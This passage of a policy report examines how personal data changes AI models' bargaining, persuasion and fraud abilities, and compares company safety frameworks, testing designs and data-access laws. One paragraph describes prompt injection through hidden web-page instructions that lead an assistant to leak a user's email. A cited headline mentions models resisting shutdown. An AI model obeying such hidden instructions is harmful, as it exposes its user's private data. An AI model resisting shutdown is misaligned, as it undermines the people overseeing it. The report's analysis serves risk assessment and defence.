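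Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the split to patience and 2% to the buyer's private knowledge of demand. But their factors together explained only about 15% of the total variation. The buyer knew demand in every trial, so the experiment can't show what the buyer would have lost without that knowledge.

These studies may understate what current models can do. Erdogan and colleagues ran all the models at low reasoning effort, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues left extended reasoning off in the Claude models. A model that spends longer planning might hold out for a better price.

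### Bargaining against people

Models played only against each other in these experiments, so the results can't show whether people would use the same knowledge better or how an informed model would treat a human customer. It might charge a customer who opens politely more than one who opens with an outrageous demand.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *PieArena* that GPT-5 matched or outperformed students at an elite American business school who had just taken a negotiation course. In one exercise about a job offer, pairs of GPT-5 agents captured 96% of the total value available to the two sides, compared with 87% for pairs of students. Both sides in these exercises had private information, but the researchers didn't vary how much each knew about the other, so the results are evidence of negotiating skill, not of whether knowing the other side's position helps.

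*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several general-purpose language models and purpose-built statistical programs in the same bargaining games, with the same information available to all. People and language models earned similar amounts. The statistical programs, which update probabilities as they receive more information, earned the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

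*LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, comes closest to varying information for both humans and AI. It compared human negotiators with four language models, with and without detailed market context. But market context is information about the subject, like the policy facts that helped AI persuade. Measuring the value of knowing an opponent's limit would require testing both humans and AI with and without that knowledge.

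### What poker programs learned

Poker shows how well a trained program can use private information. Players have to profit from their hidden cards over several rounds of betting without revealing what they hold. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. The organisers dealt each hand twice, in separate rooms, and gave a professional in one room the cards Libratus held in the other, so the match compared how well the program and the professionals played the same cards.

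Libratus had worked out its strategy largely by playing against itself. It aimed for a strategy that would be hard for anyone to beat, and didn't study its opponents' personalities or try to exploit their individual habits. The match therefore shows that a trained program can use its own private information better than experts can, but not that it can make better use of information about its opponent.

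Haggling is also harder to practise than poker. A computer can play billions of poker hands against itself under fixed rules, but it can't easily simulate a customer who takes offence and leaves. Records of real negotiations could partly make up for this, and economists have studied more than 25 million eBay negotiations. Bergemann and colleagues describe an earlier program, trained on past eBay negotiations, that outperformed human bargainers. It did so by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer, neither of which requires knowing the other side's limit.

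## Should threat models track information use or raw skill?

The program trained on eBay negotiations beat people by bargaining hard and long, so a test of how well it used facts about its opponents would have missed its strength. But much of what the trained rice buyer learned was to exploit the seller's limit, and a test without such facts would have missed that. AI companies face a choice between these kinds of test when they decide what to check before releasing a model. Several have published safety frameworks, policies that list the dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if they find them.

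### What companies track now

In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. It reserved the most serious level for a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to harm and can be measured. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause at the same scale and cost with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates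 influence operations.

The bar for severity is very high. Losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025 were $893 million and would have to grow more than 200-fold to reach even $200 billion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion often calls for a response from society but denied that this let OpenAI "off the hook". In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) covers security, monitoring and alignment, and doesn't mention persuasion.

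Manipulation returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to show how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation among four "systemic" risks and sets a lower bar, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. This bar still fits fraud badly, because the FBI's total is the sum of thousands of separate complaints. The framework has three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

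Anthropic's policies are split in a similar way. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not for persuasion. Its separate compliance framework, published in December 2025, covers harmful manipulation and sorts capabilities into tiers.

The split probably comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires them to assess the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the same four risks in a sample framework. The code's definition of manipulation mentions personalised targeting, while OpenAI's definition refers to influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

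Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, added a threshold for manipulation to the company's main framework in September 2025. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm that would not have happened without generative AI. Google calls this threshold exploratory too.

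Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) cites a representative who told reporters that the company had developed tests with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design that randomly assigns people to a baseline group without AI or to one of two groups with it. The two AI groups differ in whether the researchers explicitly steer the model, not in what it knows about the participants. The researchers record people's attitudes before and after, and what they then do.

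The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by more than 100 experts, sets no thresholds. It treats manipulation as a form of misuse and finds evidence that people use AI to manipulate others in the real world, but no evidence that this is widespread.

Neither Google's threshold nor OpenAI's description of the risk specifies how much a model should know about its targets. A company could test the same model once with no personal data and once with a year of each participant's email, and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is dangerous.

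### Why test with data

Testing a model without the data it would have in use can badly understate what it will do. In the persuasion game, o3 usually lost against a computer program when it had to find out what the program knew and wanted, but won most games when it was given that information.

OpenAI already has a principle that would prevent this mistake. It wants its tests to approximate "the full capability" an attacker could get out of a model, including by using the best tools available. If the attacker in the threat model has a stolen customer database, the model in the test should have something similar.

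The danger can also rise sharply when a model hasn't changed. Suppose a company connects a two-year-old chatbot to its users' email. The chatbot writes no better than before, but a thief who takes over an account can now ask it to write to the owner's sister about the holiday the siblings are planning.

OpenAI calls for a new assessment when "significant new features" make an old one out of date, which could cover the email connection. Google asks whether a new version of a model it has already assessed has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Read literally, that rule wouldn't cover the email connection. But Google also tries to test the kinds of systems people are likely to build with its models, so its first assessment might already have included email.

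Rules about retesting don't help when the new data come from outside the company. A criminal who buys a leaked database to use with a model won't tell the company that built the model. The company has to test the model with such data before release or accept that it doesn't know what the data would add.

An AI with a file on its victim should be compared with a person who has the same file. Google counts only the harm that AI adds, and criminals without generative AI can still buy such files. In the phishing trial at a German university, the AI's generic emails did slightly better than the human's, but the human's personalised emails did far better than the AI's. Testing only the generic emails would have led to the wrong conclusion that the AI was the more dangerous author of targeted emails.

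### Why information use is a poor measure of danger

People lose money when a scam works, no matter how well the scammer used their data. In the earlier example, AI system B persuaded more people than system A, but A had six times B's information-use efficiency. A threat model that ranked systems by efficiency would wrongly place A above B.

Information gain can fall as a system improves. A perfect player of o3's persuasion game would ask for everything it needed, so seeing the answers in advance would add almost nothing. Testers who looked only at information gain would think this player was harmless.

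The example also shows that the line between raw skill and information use is blurry. Asking good questions and remembering the answers are ways of getting information, but they count as raw skill in a test without a file. Reading a file well is also a skill, and it may improve as models become more capable overall. Both are still worth measuring because so far they haven't always risen together. Models that haggled competently over rice did worse when they knew the other side's limit.

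Another objection is that attackers are people who use AI. Comparing a person alone with a model alone leaves out the most likely attacker, a criminal who uses a model and does himself whatever it does badly. In the persuasion game, people asked the program more questions than o3 did, but o3 made better use of the answers. A person and o3 working together might have done better than either alone. A criminal might also fix a model's weakness with a one-sentence instruction. The informed rice sellers lost out because their opening prices were too low, so he could tell his agent to start high.

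Testers can't predict how well a person and a model will do together from how each does alone, so a small information gain in a test is weak reassurance. Adding a person doesn't always help, though. In the deepfake experiment, people made poor use of the AI's predictions.

### One hundred thousand targets, or one

Even a large difference in information use can matter less than the number of people an attacker reaches. Suppose a human crew and an AI system run the same scam and have equal raw skill:

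| | People reached | Victims without data | Victims with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human crew | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 22 (2.2%) |
| AI system | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 3,000 (3%) |
| AI's lead | 100-fold | 100-fold | about 136-fold |

The data raises the AI's success rate by 1 percentage point and the crew's by 0.2, so the AI gains five times as much. But its lead in victims grows only from 100-fold to 136-fold, because it reaches 100 times as many people and its success rate with the data is about 1.36 times the crew's (3% ÷ 2.2%). If the AI used the data no better than the crew, it would still have 2,200 victims.

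The data still help the AI's operator. They add 1,000 victims, compared with two for the crew, because a small gain applies to so many people. A defender would spare those 1,000 people by taking away the data, but would spare 2,970 by limiting the AI to the crew's 1,000 targets.

Whether the crew would use the data at all depends on how much time and money it takes. At the rates in the 2024 spear-phishing trial (34 minutes per person by hand, four cents per person by AI), the crew would work 567 hours for two extra victims, so a sensible crew would not use the data. The AI would spend $4,000 for an extra 1,000 victims. Much of what looks like better use of information in mass fraud may therefore just be cheaper use of it.

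The table counts victims, though, not the money they lose. A crew that can reach only 1,000 people will choose rich ones. If its 22 victims lose $50,000 each and the AI's 3,000 victims lose $300 each, the crew takes $1.1 million and the AI takes $900,000.

Now suppose the only target is a finance director who can approve a $10 million payment. Reach no longer matters, and cost hardly matters, because almost any amount of research is worth paying for. With the same success rates, the expected loss is $220,000 from the crew and $300,000 from the AI. Their raw skill is equal, so the whole difference comes from how well they use what they know about the director.

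But 2.2% is probably too low for people in this situation. With $10 million at stake, a crew can study the director for weeks, and the researcher in the German trial gained 19 points from personal data while spending seven minutes per person. Information use matters most against a few valuable targets, and skilled people have the time to use information well against those same targets. To show that AI adds danger there, a test would have to compare it with experts who had weeks to prepare.

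The EU code covers both situations, since its definition of manipulation includes targeting large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. One measure can't serve for both.

### Reporting each part separately

A better approach is to report raw skill, information gain, access to data and cost separately, and then combine them for each kind of attack. For fraud, a simple version is:

expected loss = *N* × (*s* + *g*) × *L*

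Here *N* is the number of people an attacker can reach on a given budget, *s* is the success rate without data, *g* is the information gain from data the attacker could realistically get, and *L* is the average loss per victim. Cost affects *N*, and access affects *g*. If each victim loses $500, the AI in the table causes losses of 100,000 × (0.02 + 0.01) × $500, or $1.5 million.

A company can set its threshold on the total and use the parts to see what contributes most to it. It can also use the parts to see what would change if the model got access to new records, since only *g* would need measuring again.

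Information-use efficiency doesn't appear in the formula because it makes no difference to today's losses, but it is more useful for forecasting. Suppose an ideal user of the same data would gain 10 points. The AI in the table gains only 1, so a better model could find up to 9,000 more victims without more data. If the ideal gain were 1.2 points, a better model could find at most 200 more.

The formula is too simple for some threats. If 100,000 people get the same scam, they will warn one another and *s* will fall. The formula doesn't fit elections at all, because changing 500 votes can decide the result only if the race is close.

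To fill in the formula, testers need at least the four groups from the full same-data comparison. They should add two more groups, people using the AI with and without the data, because people using AI are the most likely attackers. All human participants should have experience with the task, a reward for success and as much time as a real attacker would have, which might be minutes per target for mass fraud and weeks when the target is a finance director.

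The "with data" condition also needs several versions. One could provide what a stranger can find online, another what an assistant with access to the target's email would know, and a third what a criminal could buy. A fourth could give the model somebody else's file, to measure how much a wrong profile hurts. Testers should assign the versions at random, and only among people for whom the data exist. Otherwise they could overstate the effect of personal data, as the German trial did.

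Testers should measure a model's ability to find data separately from its ability to use it. A model that writes well from a file may fail to find the right person's file, so testers should report how often it links an account to the wrong person. They should also report the human time and computing expense, including for failed attempts.

Tests should also cover models that an attacker has trained further. In Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of such models. The hidden-fact game supports his concern, since an open model with special training did far better than any standard model.

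Testing this is slow because successes are rare. By the same statistical standards as before, it would take about 11,000 targets in each of four groups, or 44,000 in all, to show that the AI in the table gains more than the crew does. Paying each target £2.50, as in the GPT-4 debates, would cost £110,000. An AI company can afford that for an important model, but it couldn't easily repeat the test for every update.

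Testers could start by testing only the AI, with and without the data. If the data don't improve its results, testing people the same way can't reveal an AI advantage in using them, though it may still be needed to compare overall results. Simulated targets would make the first test cheaper still, but they can mislead, since people often gave in to o3 when the program simulating them would not have.

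OpenAI's preferred method, monitoring after release, measures reach well. A company can see how many messages an account sends and whether the account uploaded files on the recipients. Laboratory tests can't predict either. The company usually can't see whether a recipient paid, and it sees only what passes through its own service, so it misses criminals who run their own models.

Realistic data are the hardest part to get. Researchers can't ethically give a model stolen email, so they have to invent people or find volunteers who will share their own. Volunteers, unlike invented people, can fall for a scam, but those willing to hand over a year of email may be more trusting than most, which would make the success rates too high.

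## Would limiting access to data reduce the risk?

Nobody can recall a model once criminals have a copy, but it may be possible to keep data away from them. If a modest model becomes dangerous only when it has a file on its victim, restricting access to such files can reduce the risk, as can restricting access to the model. In the formula for expected loss, removing the data eliminates *g*, the success rate that the data add, and leaves *s*, the success rate without them. It may also reduce *L*, because criminals can no longer tell who has money.

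If nothing else changes, a restriction can prevent at most the share of successes that depend on the data, *g* / (*s* + *g*). For the AI-written emails in the German phishing trial, that share was 3.6 of 10.4 points, or 35%. For the human's emails it was 80%, so losing the data would have hurt the human attacker more. In the large British study of political conversations, personal details accounted for about 5% of the persuasion. But in the persuasion game, seeing the computer program's information and preferences accounted for 91% of o3's wins against it. Restrictions could therefore greatly reduce some attackers' success but have almost no effect on a political chatbot that persuades people by reciting facts.

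### Limits on collection and sale

The most direct way to limit access is to stop companies from gathering or selling the data. In 2026 California's legislature passed a bill that would have banned businesses from selling consumers' sensitive personal information to third parties or sharing it with them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026).

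A ban of this kind works best for facts that someone has already recorded as sensitive. It might stop a pharmacy from selling a record of a customer's pregnancy but still let a supermarket sell her shopping list, from which a model can guess that she is pregnant.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data about matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law under which an official website published the names of some public employees' partners, which can reveal the employees' sexual orientation.

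The ruling is sensible for partners' names, but it is hard to apply when a model can guess someone's health or politics from ordinary posts and purchases. Treating every record that supports such a guess as sensitive would restrict most of what shops and forums do. The law could instead treat a record as sensitive only once someone makes the guess, but it would then apply too late, and criminals would not report the guesses they make in private.

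The GDPR also requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, including those that rely on profiling. But this duty applies only when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. A slightly higher price or a well-targeted advertisement may not qualify.

### Rules on personalised prices

Lawmakers can avoid some of these difficulties by regulating what companies do with data instead of which data they hold. They have been most active on personalised pricing, where a seller uses personal data to estimate the most a customer would pay. A price tag is a final offer, and language models that could make a final offer did profit from knowing the buyer's limit.

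According to Willkie (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) examples include a delivery company that charges more because its data suggest the customer can't easily leave home, and a hotel that raises its rate for someone attending a funeral. In both cases, the seller has inferred something about the customer's circumstances.

FPF's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counted more than 100 American bills on such pricing in 2026. The table shows the main rules and proposals.

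| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Sellers must disclose that an algorithm used personal data to set a price | In force since November 2025 |
| Maryland | Large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to charge more for most food | In force since October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and food delivery services may not use personal data to set individual prices, with exceptions | Starts February 2027 |
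| New Jersey | Nobody may use personal data to set individual grocery prices, with exceptions | Starts August 2027 |
| New York City | Businesses may not use personal data to charge people different prices | Council approved it in November 2026 |
| United States | Sellers must disclose personalised prices and the types of data behind them | FTC proposed it in August 2026 |
| European Union | Sellers may not use profiling to set harmful prices for people they know to be minors or vulnerable | Commission proposed it in November 2026 |

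New Jersey's law deals with inference most directly because it covers data "derived, or inferred from other data", but it applies only to groceries and household goods. California came close to a broader ban, but its bill missed a deadline on the last day of the session, according to Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, says the agency has no power to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances, as Durbin (2026) reports in *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*.

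The European proposal is weaker than it sounds. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that it applies only if the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, and that sellers don't have to process extra data to find out. A pricing model could learn to charge confused or desperate people more without anyone at the company classifying them as vulnerable.

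Discounts are another way around these rules. A shop that wants to charge some customers $12 and the rest $10 can set the shelf price at $12 and send $2 coupons to everyone it thinks wouldn't pay that much. Maryland bans only higher prices and exempts promotional offers, so its law may allow this. New Jersey exempts a discount only if the conditions are public and the same for everyone who meets them.

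It is too early to say whether any of these laws protect customers. Most haven't taken effect, and the size of the problem is unclear because public evidence of the practice is limited, according to Smalley (2026) in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. Their answers could be a starting point for measuring the laws' effects.

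### What an assistant may remember or read

An AI assistant that reads its user's email and remembers their conversations gathers in one place the information a fraudster would otherwise have to search for. Its developer can make it forget each conversation, keep work and private information separate, or ask permission before opening a mailbox.

How much this helps depends on how the attacker gets in. A thief with the password to the mailbox can download the messages and give them to another model, so limits on the assistant make little difference. But some attackers control only the assistant, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads (prompt injection). If the assistant can open only the message its user is asking about, such an attacker can get only that message instead of ten years of messages.

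Limiting an assistant's memory probably does less to stop it from winning people's trust, judging by the experiments on relationship advice and week-long texting. Neither experiment tested whether such limits prevent fraud. The limits also inconvenience honest users, who must explain their allergies or family situation again each time.

### Biological data

Nobody can read a long genetic sequence and see everything it does, but a model can learn patterns from a huge number of sequences. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), AI tools for biology will probably keep depending on large datasets. A small part of these data could help a model assist in making dangerous pathogens.

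In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting biological data into five levels. The vast majority of data would be in the lowest level, which would have no restrictions. At higher levels, researchers would have to prove their identity or get approval for a particular use. The most sensitive data would stay in secure research environments, where scientists could run their programs but take away only results that had passed a safety check.

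The rules would cover only new data, because nobody can recall data already on the open web. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) also stresses this problem. New biological data are in one respect easier to control than personal data, because producing them takes money and expertise, while people produce personal data just by living.

There is some evidence that withholding data limits what models can do. The developers of two biological models left certain virus data out of training, and both models did worse on virus-related tasks. When other researchers later trained one of them on such data, it improved. But the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds that leaving data out has only partly worked. The access rules are still a proposal. Secure environments such as England's OpenSAFELY already work for health records, but not yet for training large AI models.

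Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels assume a model needs a particular kind of data to gain the corresponding ability. If models can gain that ability from unrestricted data, the levels will need revision. The rules would also have to apply in every country with major biological laboratories, or the data would leak through the most permissive one.

Limiting access to data would burden legitimate researchers. At the US National Institutes of Health, committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to consider a request. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal and public money for secure computing. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the rules would have worked in early 2020. The proposal would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but in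 the first days nobody knows how significant an outbreak will become.

An alternative is to control access to the AI models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a plan from the nonprofit NTI that would base access to each biological AI model on its risk. The two approaches can work together, since a freely available model is less worrying if the data needed to make it dangerous are hard to get.

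### Public text and the needs of defenders

Much personal data is already public. The agent that identified Hacker News users worked from what those users had posted themselves. A new law can't remove the copies that other people have made.

Hiding such text would also make it much less useful. Someone who asks a forum about a rare illness or a visa problem has to give details to get a useful answer, and the answer helps strangers only if they can find it. In 2023 Reddit began charging for large-scale access to its posts and cut off Pushshift, an archive that many researchers relied on. Researchers lost a convenient source, but users did not regain their privacy because copies of the older posts still circulate.

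A milder measure is to limit how many profiles one visitor can read in an hour. That would slow an attacker who wants to search every profile, but not a stalker with only a few suspects.

Defenders need personal data as well. A bank can spot a stolen card by comparing each payment with the customer's habits. In *Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection* (2016), Alejandro Correa Bahnsen and colleagues tested this on real transactions from a European card processor. They gave several fraud-detection models extra information about whether a payment came at an unusual time of day for that customer. On average, the models then saved 13% more money.

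A card thief usually doesn't know when the customer normally shops, so the bank can use the customer's shopping history to spot suspicious purchases. Forbidding this would help the thief. Under the GDPR, fraud prevention is a legitimate reason to process personal data. Banning the sale of the same history to strangers would barely affect the bank's fraud detection.

Some defences need no personal data. In the 2024 spear-phishing study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected well over 90% of phishing emails, with few false alarms, by analysing the emails themselves.

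### Trusting an AI with secrets

People could also give an AI more private information on the condition that it uses the information for their benefit. Lawyers and doctors already have this kind of duty, and legal scholars use the term "information fiduciary" for a company or system that owes a similar duty to the people whose data it holds.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested the idea with 344 people negotiating in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In the scenario, the seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Participants earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good the final agreement was for them. Both people in a pair could earn the full bonus.

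In the control group, the pair's agreement was final. In the other group, after the pair reached an agreement, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately for three minutes about what they wanted. It then drafted a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both sides accepted.

The timing matters because secrets lose much of their bargaining value once there is a deal. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while negotiating the price, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once they agree on a price, the buyer can safely reveal the deadline, and may find that the seller wants a quick sale too.

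Both sides accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). On a seven-point scale, people in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64, compared with 4.90 in the control group. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.38 to 1.11. They also thought the agreement was fairer. The AI kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 pairs and added other terms, mostly about when and how to pay and who would handle the transfer.

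The experiment is stronger evidence that people like such a service than that it benefits them. Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction, not the value of the agreements, and they note that the control group had no comparable conversation afterwards. People may have enjoyed the attention, or the promise of a "win-win" improvement.

It is also unclear how much the secrets contributed. Payment dates and transfer arrangements belong in almost any sale of a web domain, and GPT-4.1 might have suggested them without interviewing anyone. A third group, in which the AI proposed terms after seeing only the original agreement, would show what the secrets added.

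Outside the laboratory, people would also need a reason to trust whoever runs the AI. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen argue that a company can't be loyal to its users when its shareholders profit from those users' data. Yang and Nyarko reply that their AI served two people in one sale and made no money from what those people told it. A commercial service would have to avoid profiting from what its users told it, while holding the deadlines and reservation prices of all of them.
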